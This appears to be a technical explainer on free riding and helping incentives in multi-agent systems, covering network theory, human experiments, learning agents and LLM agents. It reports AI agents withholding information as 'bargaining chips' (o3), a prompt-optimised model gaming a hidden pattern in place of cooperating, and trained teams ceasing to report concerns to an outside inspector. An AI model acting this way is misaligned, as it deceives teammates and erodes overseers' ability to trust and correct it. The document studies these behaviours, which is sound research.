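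In the grid, each agent's effort reaches three others. If every link has strength β, the largest eigenvalue is 3β. It equals 1 at the efficient outcome, so β is 1/3. Elliott and Golub show that in one kind of efficient bargain, where agents trade effort at individual prices, each agent's effort equals the sum of the efforts it receives, each weighted by the strength of its link. The centre receives from all eight others, so it contributes a third of their combined effort, which is a quarter of all the effort in the grid. In the free-riding equilibria, it contributes nothing.

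The other agents may also be unable to reach a deal without the centre. If it doesn't contribute, each of the other eight still benefits from two others, but the largest eigenvalue falls to 2β. If β is 0.4 when nobody is making an effort, the eigenvalue is 1.2 with the centre and 0.8 without it, so the other eight can't make a mutually beneficial deal among themselves. An agent can be essential even if it gives little. Elliott and Golub describe a group of four in which the only essential agent is the one that provides the smallest benefits, because every cycle of benefits passes through it.

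This bargain gives designers a benchmark, since an agent that receives help from everyone should normally be among the biggest contributors. But selfish learning agents may not find it, because it depends on negotiation and enforceable prices, and ordinary training has neither.

### How people behave at the centre

People do not seem to adjust their generosity to the number of others they can help. Caria and Fafchamps (2017), in *Expectations, Network Centrality, and Public Good Contributions*, ran an experiment with 381 male farmers in the Indian state of Maharashtra. In the standard version, eight players formed a star, with one at the centre linked to the seven around it. Each player had three 50-rupee notes and decided how many to put into a common pot. For every note contributed, the giver and each of the giver's neighbours received either 30 or 40 rupees, depending on the session.

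At the 40-rupee rate, a player lost 10 rupees by contributing a note. An outer player's note gave 40 rupees to the centre, while the centre's note gave 40 rupees to each of seven people, or 280 in all. After subtracting the contributor's loss, the centre's note raised the group's total by 270 rupees, and an outer player's note raised it by 30.

The farmers chose how much to contribute in each position before they knew which one they would have. They gave about half their money in either position. The most common plan for the centre was to match the others' average contribution. Groups achieved about 50 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation, but would have achieved 82 per cent if the centre had always given everything. That would also have halved the gap between the centre's earnings and everyone else's.

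In some sessions, Caria and Fafchamps announced what the group expected the central player to give. The share of decisions that matched this expectation rose by 11.5 percentage points, but average contributions did not rise overall, because about as many players had overestimated the expectation as had underestimated it. Contributions rose by 13 per cent in groups whose members had weak ties outside the experiment.

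Central players can be even less generous when they already receive enough. Caria and Fafchamps cite a 2012 experiment by Rosenkranz and Weitzel in which central players contributed less than others. In that game, as in Bramoullé and Kranton's model, players gained less from contributing the more they received. In the Indian experiment, however, every extra note had the same value.

Group size and status may matter too. *Connectors and Influencers* (Choi, Goyal and Moisan, 2019) analyses a game in which people buy information and pay for links to others who have it. In theory, the network always becomes a star, with one player at the centre. In small groups the central player buys the information for everyone, but in large groups there is also an equilibrium where that player buys nothing and only connects the others. *Competition for status creates superstars* (van Leeuwen, Offerman and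 Schram, 2020) studied a similar game in the laboratory. Giving players a benefit for each link they attracted led to more stable and efficient networks. In large groups, it produced "superstars", central players whose networks were more efficient than the equilibrium stars predicted by the theory.

Learning agents have no built-in habit of matching others, so whether they contribute depends on their reward. In the Indian game at the 40-rupee rate, an agent at the centre would contribute if the weight w on each other player's outcome were above 10/280, or about 0.04. An outer agent would need a w above 0.25. Giving every agent the same weight between these two values could therefore get the centre to contribute while the others kept their money.

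### Who cares about whom

Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, tested learning agents in the apple-gathering games Harvest and Cleanup. Each agent's reward was its own outcome plus the outcomes of certain neighbours in a network, so w was 1 for those neighbours and 0 for everyone else.

In one version, agents cared about all their direct neighbours, and in another, only about neighbours on the shortest path to the best-connected agent. In a five-agent star, the outer agents' only neighbour is the centre, so the versions differ mainly in whether the centre cares about them. The centre behaved very differently as a result. The table shows averages over five training runs. An equal share of the reward would be 20 per cent.

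| Measure for the agent at the centre | Agents care about all neighbours | Agents care only about the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning as a share of cleaning plus apples eaten | 100% | Under 1% |
| Share of group reward in Cleanup | 0% | About 66% |
| Share of group reward in Harvest | About 3% | About 38% |

An agent in the same position was therefore a pure contributor under one reward and almost a pure free rider under the other. If a designer gives a central agent an egoistic reward and makes the other agents care about that agent, it will probably take a lot and give little back.

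Making the central agent selfless is not a reliable solution either. When agents in the star network cared about all their neighbours in Harvest, in only two of the five runs did the central agent learn to protect the apples by firing at agents that took too many. In the other three, the outer agents fought over the apples, and the group did worse than in any of the other networks.

In a different five-agent network, agents playing Harvest earned a group reward of 104 to 120 when they cared about all their neighbours, and 76 to 86 when they cared only about neighbours leading to the best-connected agents. With 20 agents on a larger map, caring about all neighbours gave the lower reward, 55 to 62 compared with 64 to 73. The highest group reward in the five-agent network, 150.5, came from mixing several kinds of concern and tuning their weights during training.

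Direct evidence on hoarding by central learning agents is scarce, and Gao and Ventresca describe research on networked agents in social dilemmas as limited. Their agents have no stocks to send, so a central agent that takes most of the apples is free riding on others' restraint or cleaning, not hoarding resources it was given. Siedler raised the possibility of an overstocked central tower but did not measure it. A more direct test would be to train the tower agents once with the three nearest neighbours and once with the more balanced lists, then compare what the last unit is worth at each tower.

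## When the agents are language models

In most of the experiments so far, the agents learned all their behavior from rewards. A language model already has habits from being trained on a vast amount of human writing and then to follow instructions, and the designer of a multi-agent system often doesn't train it further. Instead, the designer states the incentive in a prompt, the text that tells the model its situation and its goal. A line such as "you earn $1,000 for each item you share" replaces the helping bonus, but no learning algorithm makes the model act on it. The model may follow the incentive, ignore it, or help regardless of the incentive. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found all three behaviors, sometimes in the same model.

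### Helping that costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested the easiest case they could construct. Ten copies of one model start with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and hand in finished tasks, and a public list shows who holds what. A sender keeps its own copy, so it loses nothing by helping, as if the neighbour's loss in the 6-and-2 example were 0. It also earns nothing by helping, because an agent receives revenue only for the tasks it hands in, at $10,000 each. But the researchers prompt every agent to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate.

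The best policy is for each agent to ask for every piece it is missing, send whatever others ask for, and hand in each task as soon as it is complete. An agent can finish a task the round after it requests the missing pieces, so each agent can complete its two tasks every two rounds, or about 200 tasks for the group over 20 rounds. A simple program that followed this policy averaged 204.

Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to tell whether the agents were unable to cooperate or unwilling to. In one setup the program sends all the requests and the agents only have to answer them, and in the other it answers all the requests, so the agents only have to ask for the right pieces and hand in the tasks. Two further tests changed the prompt. One spelled out the best policy, and the other offered a bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent. The table gives the tasks completed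 as a percentage of the 204 that the program completed.

| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Answers automated | Policy spelled out | $1,000 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
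| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |

The clearest case of unwillingness to help is o3. It could do the task almost perfectly when the program answered its requests, but it did not answer requests from other agents. Yadav and colleagues recorded its private reasoning and found that in 39 per cent of it, o3 planned to withhold information or use it as leverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did so. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information would be "a great bargaining chip", although the task had no market.

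The evidence that o3-mini and GPT-5-mini were reluctant to share is weaker. Both did much worse with automated requests than in the ordinary game, where o3-mini had answered 95 per cent of requests. Reluctance alone doesn't explain why o3-mini would share less once the program made the requests. Perhaps the large number of automatic requests confused these models, or they helped less when they were no longer asking for anything themselves.

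The bonus, a tenth of a task's value, nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. Agents received it for every piece they sent, whether or not it was useful. This was harmful when cities were sharing ventilators, but fairly safe here, because sending an unneeded copy takes nothing away from anyone and the program ignored duplicates.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that explicit instructions help models that lack competence and bonuses help models that lack cooperation. Their results only partly fit this. GPT-5-mini was highly competent when others answered it, yet it gained more from the instructions than from the bonus. GPT-4.1-mini, the least competent model, still completed only 10 per cent of the possible tasks with instructions. One instruction was to send information to agents that had requested it, which directly addressed unwillingness. Seven of the eight models did better with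 the instructions than with the bonus, so a designer should probably try instructions first.

A third change hid the other agents' revenues, the public messages and each agent's own earlier thoughts. GPT-4.1-mini's output more than doubled, though from a very low level, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15 per cent. Some models may become competitive when they can compare earnings, and others may use the same information to coordinate.

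Across all eight models, Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between general ability and output, although o3 did cooperate less than o3-mini, as the paper's title would suggest of a more capable model. With so few models, only a very strong correlation would have shown up. The models are also old. By late 2026, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2, Anthropic to Claude Fable 5.2, Google to Gemini 4 and DeepSeek to V4.1.

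### A warning that costs the sender

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests newer models in a game where helping reduces an agent's own reward. In this Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, each of two agents chooses from a list of options with visible values. One option on each list is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent that checks its partner's list incurs a query cost, k, and gives up the chance to answer an easy question worth 0.35 to it. It can then post a warning. The team succeeds if both agents choose their most valuable safe option.

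To isolate the incentive, Malenfant replaced one agent with a script that always queries, warns correctly and heeds warnings. The team then succeeds only if the remaining agent queries. Success is worth 1 in total, and that agent receives a share α of it. Querying therefore earns it α − k, and answering the easy question earns it 0.35. (It also earns 0.15 for its own correct choice, but it gets that either way.) Querying pays when

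α > 0.35 + k.

At a query cost of 0.10, the agent needs a share above 0.45 to gain from querying. With a share of 0.30, it would lose 0.15 by querying, although the pair would gain 0.70, including 0.15 for the partner's correct choice. Holmstrom described this problem in teams.

Malenfant had each model make 3,015 decisions across nine query costs and many shares, then found the share at which the model began to query more than half the time. Three models switched close to the predicted boundary.

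| Model | Average error in the switching point | Queries when it would lose 0.05 | Queries at the boundary | Queries when it would gain 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 3% | Over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.8 queried in 46 per cent of all the cases where querying reduced its own payoff, but in only 15 per cent of cases just below the boundary. It must therefore have helped more often at some of the larger losses than at the smallest one. Its small error obscures this pattern, and the switching point alone would make it look like a purely self-interested agent.

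Claude Fable 5 had no switching point. It queried in 97.9 per cent of the decisions where doing so reduced its own payoff. It answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so it had not misunderstood them. In some explanations, it acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice. Muse Spark 1.1 also queried more than half the time at every share, though noticeably more often when its share was high.

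### When the partner may not help

In free play, both agents are copies of the same model and share the team's success equally. At a query cost of 0.10, each earns 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if neither does. If only one queries, it loses 0.10 and the other earns 0.50. A self-interested agent should therefore query only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that its partner will too.

Fable 5 behaved quite differently here. It queried 56 per cent of the time when querying was free, 6 per cent at a cost of 0.15, and never at 0.40. Its teams never succeeded, whatever the query cost. Formatting errors explain some of this, since only about half of Fable's agents kept to the required answer format at the standard cost of 0.10. But the fall in querying as the cost rose looks like a real response to the cost. A query was certain to make the team succeed with the script, but it might achieve nothing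 with another copy of Fable, which could have made the sacrifice seem pointless.

GPT-5.6 Sol moved in the other direction. When the query cost is between 0.15 and 0.30, both agents are better off if both query, but each would gain by leaving the querying to the other. Malenfant found that Sol still queried about 80 per cent of the time at costs of 0.20 and 0.25. It stopped almost completely at 0.40, where querying no longer benefits the pair either. Sol followed its private interest with a scripted partner but acted more in the pair's interest with a copy of itself, probably because the scripted test stated the agent's private share, while free play scored the pair's average result.

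One of these tests is not enough to label a model selfish or generous. The results also come from specific versions, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced with GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2.

### A better score with almost no helping

A designer can also improve the prompt automatically. Malenfant used GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its own attempts and their scores, writes new instructions for itself, and keeps those that score better. On Muse Spark, GEPA raised team success from 22 to 100 per cent, but the share of agents that queried fell from 51 to 0.3 per cent.

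Muse had found that the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. Malenfant had designed the game this way deliberately. Nobody told the agents, but Muse could infer the pattern from the scores of many episodes. All three of its optimised prompts ended up with the same rule, to avoid the highest-value option and take the next one.

This is the better policy as long as the pattern holds. Two agents that both query earn 0.55 each, while two that know the rule and answer their easy questions can earn 1.00. Malenfant changed the pattern but kept the optimised prompts. When the unsafe option was independent of the visible values, Muse's team success dropped to 12.5 per cent, and when the lowest-value option was always the unsafe one, it dropped to 0. With its original prompt, Muse scored 89 and 100 per cent in the same two tests.

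The same training can produce either policy. With one of three optimised prompts, Claude Opus 4.8 always queried and kept succeeding after the pattern changed. With the other two, it used the learned shortcut and failed in the same way as Muse. All three prompts had scored 100 per cent before the change, so the scores did not show which policy each had produced.

### Rewarding queries that change the outcome

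Malenfant's remedy is CREDIT, short for Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer. It changes how the program scores candidate prompts:

1. For each visible situation, the program creates four versions that look identical but hide different unsafe options. No rule based on the visible values can solve all four.
2. It plays each version through to the final choices, once with the query and once with the best alternative that doesn't involve querying.
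3. The query earns the difference between the two results, after subtracting its cost and the forgone reward for the easy question.
4. The prompt receives credit only for the smallest gain across the four versions, and none if that gain is negative.

This is a difference reward with a stricter test, since the query must improve the result in every version. The program also trains querying, warning and heeding warnings separately before combining them. Otherwise, a useful query might receive no reward because the partner ignored the warning.

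With prompts from CREDIT, Muse and Opus always queried and always succeeded, whichever option was unsafe. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B queried 99 per cent of the time, but its teams succeeded in only 42 per cent of the original games because agents often failed to pass on or use the information.

The credit for causal contribution may have contributed little to the results, at least for Opus. Suppose both agents query and score 0.55. If one answers its easy question instead, the pair's score drops to 0.20 when the uninformed partner chooses badly, but rises to 0.775 when the partner happens to choose well. The smallest gain from querying is then 0.55 − 0.775 = −0.225, so the query earns no credit. According to Malenfant's appendix, all three Opus prompts had this result in the final stage of training. The results must have come mostly from the four versions and the separate training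 stages.

CREDIT's prompts can also lead agents to ask for help they don't need. When the lowest-value option was always unsafe, an agent could safely pick the highest. Opus still queried every time, and none of those queries improved the score. An agent that keeps querying after the pattern changes will make some useless queries. That tradeoff is worth accepting to guard against rare and serious dangers, but probably not for routine requests.

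### Paying the fair share whatever the risk

Agents that always help can look cooperative while ignoring the stakes. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game about preventing a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, they can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool reaches 120, they keep what they have left. If it doesn't, they lose everything with a known probability.

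An equal share of the target is 20 units, and a group that reaches the target keeps an average of 20 units per player. A group that contributes nothing keeps an average of 36 units per player when the risk is 10 per cent and 4 when it is 90 per cent. The group therefore does best by contributing nothing when the risk is below 50 per cent and exactly 120 units when it is above.

The table shows the average contribution per player when all six were copies of the same model. In the last three columns, the prompt was more neutral, and each agent was also told that only its own final payoff mattered.

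| Model | Ordinary prompt, no risk | Ordinary prompt, 10% and 90% risk combined | Own payoff only, no risk | Own payoff only, 10% risk | Own payoff only, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
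| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk and contributing helped nobody. Huynh and colleagues found that neutral wording, without the statement about the agent's own payoff, made little difference. Stating the goal stopped most of these contributions, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed little at low risk and a full share at high risk.

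When Huynh and colleagues asked Haiku, Gemini and Luna in separate calls which strategy had the higher payoff, the models mostly answered correctly and changed their answers when the risk changed. In the game, however, they kept contributing the same amount. Their behavior was therefore not simply a failure to work out the payoffs, and designers cannot assume that a model that understands an incentive will act on it.

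Habits like these can also be fragile. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and then nothing in the last. Its groups reached the target in only 2 per cent of games, though they would have succeeded every time if each agent had repeated its previous move in the last round. Groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent succeeded in 11 of 30 games, whereas groups of six Gemini agents never failed. Grok had the opposite fault and kept contributing after the target was safe. When Luna played with five Grok agents, it free rode and contributed only 10.5 units, but the group needed no more from it.

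Within any one group, the player that contributes least earns the most, unless the group is certain to lose everything. An operator that keeps copying the best earner can therefore end up with more free riders. Huynh and colleagues simulated this using payoffs from their games. In a population of six agents, copying high earners favoured Qwen. At 90 per cent risk, the selected groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for models picked at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because a Qwen agent's missed contributions also hurt other Qwen agents. The designer should therefore compare agents across many groups.

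Huynh and colleagues ran only ten games per condition. They also never showed the agents the pool's running total, so some of the unnecessary payments may have been arithmetic errors.

### Reasoning models that free ride

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, suggested that language models become more selfish when they reason at length before answering. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public-goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The program multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. If all seven play together, a contributor gets back only 0.23 of each token it gives, but each agent earns 52 tokens per round if all contribute fully and 40 if nobody contributes.

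In every round, the agents also chose between a group without sanctions and one where they could spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues classed an agent as a free rider in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer. They found no free riders among GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, which do not produce long reasoning before answering. Among the reasoning models, the free-rider rate was 69 per cent for o1-mini and 51 per cent for o1-preview. o1-mini's explanations included the statement that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

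The cooperative models relied mainly on rewards, whereas people in a similar experiment had mostly used punishment. Rewarding another agent reduced the giver's own payoff, so an agent could have left the rewarding to others (the second-order free-rider problem). Most of these models gave rewards anyway, and the problem did not stop them from cooperating.

It is less clear that reasoning caused the free riding. Across the three levels of reasoning effort for OpenAI's o3-mini, from lowest to highest, the average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, and the share of free riders went from 7 to 0 to 30 per cent. Cooperation did not decline steadily on either measure, and the highest level was run only once. The prompt also gave the agents no goal, so it was unclear whether each should maximise its own tokens or the group's. All these models are now obsolete. Malenfant's results for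 GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence about recent models, and its teams succeeded every time at the standard query cost.

### Lazy partners in jointly trained teams

Some designers train the language models together rather than only prompting them. The incentive then works through learning again, and lazy agents, which contribute almost nothing to the team, can reappear.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of agents that solve mathematics problems. One agent plans and checks, the other does the calculations, and both learn from whether the final answer is right. To measure an agent's influence, Zhang and colleagues hid one of its messages from the model and recorded how much the next message changed. During training with an existing method called ReMA, the calculating agent's influence fell almost to zero. It often left its turn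 blank or copied the planner. A prompt that discouraged trivial replies helped only partly.

They traced some of the laziness to the training formula, which averages over the number of turns in a conversation so that long conversations don't dominate. If one conversation reaches the right answer in two turns and another in six, each turn in the short one counts three times as much. Conversations in which one agent does nothing tend to be shorter, so training reinforces doing nothing. No agent gains by this, though a designer could easily mistake it for free riding.

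Zhang and colleagues removed the averaging and added a reward for influence on the next message. They also let the agent that does the calculations discard its earlier work and start again. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests for two sizes of Qwen2.5, an older model.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Two agents with ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
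| Two agents with the changes | 58.4 | 62.5 |

Before the changes, a second agent made the result worse. Dropping only the influence reward considerably reduced the larger reported gains, for example from 52.3 to 45.3 on one set of olympiad problems with the smaller model. But a misleading message can influence the next one as much as a helpful message can, so the reward for right answers has to counteract any incentive to mislead. Removing an agent and comparing the team's results measures that agent's contribution more directly, but *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* reports that the benefits of this approach vary across models and datasets.

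Shared rewards do not always produce lazy agents. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine agents, in which one acted as chief executive and hired the others. All the agents' actions received the same credit, based on the team's result. The teams learned to divide work and review each other's output. On a test of advanced mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 39.0 per cent as a team and 23.8 per cent alone. Much of the advantage came from doing more work. A single agent that wrote as much text as a whole team recovered about four fifths of the average gain across tests, but it took about three times as long.

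*s³* (2026) also gives every member the same credit, and compares whole teams that attempt the same problem. In *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), however, training with shared credit made a web-research team less accurate. Crediting the assistants for the usefulness of their reports raised accuracy to 73.5 per cent, 2.5 points higher than with shared credit. Zarov and colleagues say they needed very large batches of training examples to make shared credit work, as one would expect when each agent's contribution is hard to detect. Individual credit is therefore safer when computing power is limited.

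Training on a shared reward did not make Zarov and colleagues' agents cooperate reliably in other settings. In a public-goods game they were not trained on, average contributions reached 81 per cent of the agents' tokens midway through training, then fell to 31 per cent and ended at about half. When agents could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 per cent throughout. The agents did not talk more about self-interest as training went on, but in a related game they increasingly expressed concern that others would not cooperate, and chose the safe option.

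The collective reward also covered only the team. In one test, the agents could report a concern about their situation to an independent inspector. Every team did so early in training, but from the midpoint on, at most 7 per cent of teams did. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting fell because the agents had never earned anything by telling outsiders, but did not test this explanation.

### Paying for what a message adds

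One language model usually helps another by telling it something. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) designed a bonus for helpful messages. Several agents must choose the best option from a table of ratings, and each sees only part of the table. A program calculates the probability each agent should assign to the correct option, given what it knows, and rewards a message for raising that probability.

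Suppose two listeners each give the correct option a probability of 1/4, and a new rating raises this to 1/2. Each listener's doubling counts as one bit, so the sender earns 2 bits. Repeating the same rating earns nothing, just as a second unit earns nothing under a bonus for filling a shortfall. Each statement also incurs a small penalty, so repetition lowers the sender's reward. An agent that makes a request earns credit for what a truthful answer would add.

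Chen and colleagues also give a statement a positive reward only if it is true and the sender has evidence for it. Otherwise, an agent could earn a reward by inventing a rating that happens to favour the right option. A true rating can favour the wrong option for a while, for example when the best option has one poor score. The program does not penalise the agent for sharing such a rating, because a penalty would teach agents to hide inconvenient facts.

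After this training, three small models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B) improved on all seven collaboration tasks that were new to them. They also had higher combined scores than versions trained only on the team's final result. The method needs a training task where the program can calculate each fact's value, but the models evidently kept sharing useful facts in tasks where the program can't calculate this.

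Developers of large commercial models have begun to use helping bonuses too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a team mode trained with a reward for results, a bonus that encourages delegation and communication, and a penalty for taking too long. With eight hours per task, teams scored 30.0 per cent on a programming test, compared with 20.4 per cent for a single agent. Rewarding communication for its own sake would encourage pointless messages, which the time penalty presumably limits. Because the reported comparison is between a team and a single agent, it does not show how much the bonus contributed.

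## Testing whether the reward helped the group

Because training reward includes the bonuses, a designer needs a separate test to find out whether a helping bonus benefited the group. It has four steps:

1. Stop training, leave out the bonus and add up the agents' real outcomes.
2. Run three fixed rules in the same episodes: never transfer, share everything equally, and send in proportion to need.
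3. Train again without the bonus, then without the weight on others' outcomes, then without the cap on stocks, with several runs each time.
4. Test the trained agents with unfamiliar partners and in changed conditions.

### Five measures on one small group

Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, hold 12 units between them. A is central because it can exchange units with all the others. B and D can exchange units with each other, but C can exchange them only with A. An agent scores 40 if it has exactly what it needs. It loses 6 points for every unit it lacks, gains 1 for every spare unit and loses 1 for every unit it sends. Sending a spare unit to an agent in need therefore lowers the sender's score by 2 and raises the recipient's by 6, as in the 6-and-2 example.

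The designer gives an agent a bonus of 3 for every unit it sends, whoever receives it. An agent then gains a net 1 by sending a spare unit to any other agent, so the agents pass their spare units around. The table shows one possible result. Its last column excludes the bonus.

| Agent | Need | Stock at start | Stock at end | Units sent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (central) | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 39 |
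| B | 2 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 33 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 38 |
| D | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 16 |

Total welfare is 126, and the worst-off agent, D, has 16. The central agent holds 6 of the 12 units, or half. The agents sent 14 units and reduced the group's total shortfall from 5 units to 4, or by 0.07 units per unit sent. The Gini coefficient is 0.15, which is the sum of the gaps between the outcomes of every pair of agents (74) divided by the number of agents times total welfare (4 × 126).

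A designer needs several measures because no single number can describe a group whose members' interests partly conflict, as Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) point out in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*.

### Three rules to beat

The next table compares these agents with the three fixed rules.

| Measure | Never transfer | Share equally | Send in proportion to need | Bonus per unit sent |
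|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 135 | 141 | 155 | 126 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Worst-off agent | 10 | 22 | 36 | 16 |
| Units sent | 0 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Shortfall filled per unit sent | – | 0.5 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Central agent's share | 25% | 25% | 17% | 50% |

The bonus raised the number of transfers from 0 to 14 and lowered welfare from 135 to 126. The training reward did not show this drop, because the bonuses added 42 and brought it to 168. The Gini coefficient and the worst-off agent's outcome also looked better than with no transfers, because one unit reached D. The agents wasted nearly all the other transfers, and A ended up with four spare units while D still lacked four.

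Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) found something similar in an experiment with *SocialJax*, a set of nine simulated social dilemmas. They measured cooperation in the apple-picking game Harvest by counting the apples that agents left to regrow. In the open version, agents with a strongly altruistic reward left about 38 apples, compared with 24 for agents with a fully collective reward. But the altruistic agents collected only 255 apples, while the collective agents collected 420, because the altruistic agents held back even when picking would have done no harm.

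The no-transfer rule is the easiest comparison to forget, and it was the one that showed the weakness of the ventilator-sharing cities. Even a crude rule can be hard to beat. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in a version of Harvest with hidden rules and compared them with a script that eats apples as soon as it can. All eight did better than the script, but only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol did clearly better.

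### Removing one part at a time

To learn whether part of a design matters, the designer has to retrain the agents without that part. The lookout-tower study didn't do this for its bonus. Switching off the bonus after training doesn't show whether it mattered, because the agents have already learned from it.

Suppose the designer of the four-agent group now combines a weight w of 0.5 on others' outcomes, a bonus of 3 for each unit of shortfall filled, and a cap that stops any agent from receiving units once it holds three. The table gives total welfare if the agents send one unit at a time and learn to do whatever raises their reward. In the last column, sending a unit costs 3 instead of 1.

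| Design | Sending costs 1 | Sending costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 143 | 139 |
| No bonus | 143 | 135 |
| No weight | 143 | 135 |
| No bonus and no weight | 135 | 135 |
| No cap | 155 | 145 |

When sending costs 1, removing either the bonus or the weight changes nothing, but removing both ends all helping. This is because each one alone adds 3 to the sender's reward, enough to cover its loss of 2. When sending costs 3, the sender loses 4, and only the two together are enough. Since removing one part at a time can miss the effect of parts that do similar jobs, a designer should also remove such parts in pairs.

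The cap does harm in both columns because D needs six units but is allowed to hold only three. A test on a group with equal needs would not have shown this harm.

### How much results vary between runs

Two training runs of the same design can end very differently, because the agents explore at random. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues trained agents in Cleanup with several values of w. These are the average returns, with the standard deviation between runs.

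| w | Return in Cleanup |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 ± 87 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 ± 340 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 ± 410 |
| 1 | 970 ± 90 |

With a spread this large, the gap between w = 0.5 and w = 0.75 would reach twice its standard error with about six runs of each design. The gap between w = 0.25 and w = 0.75 would need about 280 runs of each. In a simpler coin-collecting game, runs at w = 0.5 were practically identical. A designer can do a few runs first to measure the spread, then decide how many more are needed.

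*Territory Paint Wars* (2026) uses a competitive game, so it has no helping to measure, but it shows how much runs of the same design can differ. Its ten runs had win rates between 55.7 and 93.9 per cent against an opponent that moves at random. All the measurements come from episode 12,000, so nobody could pick each run's best moment. The two weakest runs were still improving at that point, so they may have been learning slowly rather than badly.

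Pairing runs makes small effects easier to detect. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) compares agents with and without a toll on crowding. It pairs each run that has the toll with a run that doesn't, using the same starting positions for both, so a lucky start helps both equally.

### Reading free riding off a Schelling diagram

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, has two lines plotted against the number of other agents that help. One line shows what an agent gets by helping, and the other shows what it gets by not helping. Where the second line is higher, an agent gets more by free riding.

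The numbers below come from the turn-taking version of the 6-and-2 example, where each of the four agents is in need a quarter of the time.

| Number of other helpers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | −1.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Not helping | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Helping, with a bonus of 3 per unit sent | 0.75 | 2.00 | 1.83 | 1.75 |

Without the bonus, not helping gives an agent a higher payoff in every column. Hughes and colleagues distinguish two reasons for this, which are fear on the left, where a lone helper would give without receiving, and greed on the right, where an agent can rely on the others to help. The two need different remedies, because an agent held back only by fear will help once it expects enough others to help.

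The diagram also shows how many agents must help before helpers do better than they would if nobody helped. Here the minimum is two helpers, who get 0.50 each instead of 0. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) notes that dilemmas with a larger minimum generally need more coordination.

With the bonus, helping gives an agent a higher reward than not helping in every column. The designer should still draw the table both with and without the bonus, because the first two rows show how the agents' behavior will tend to change if they keep learning after the bonus stops.

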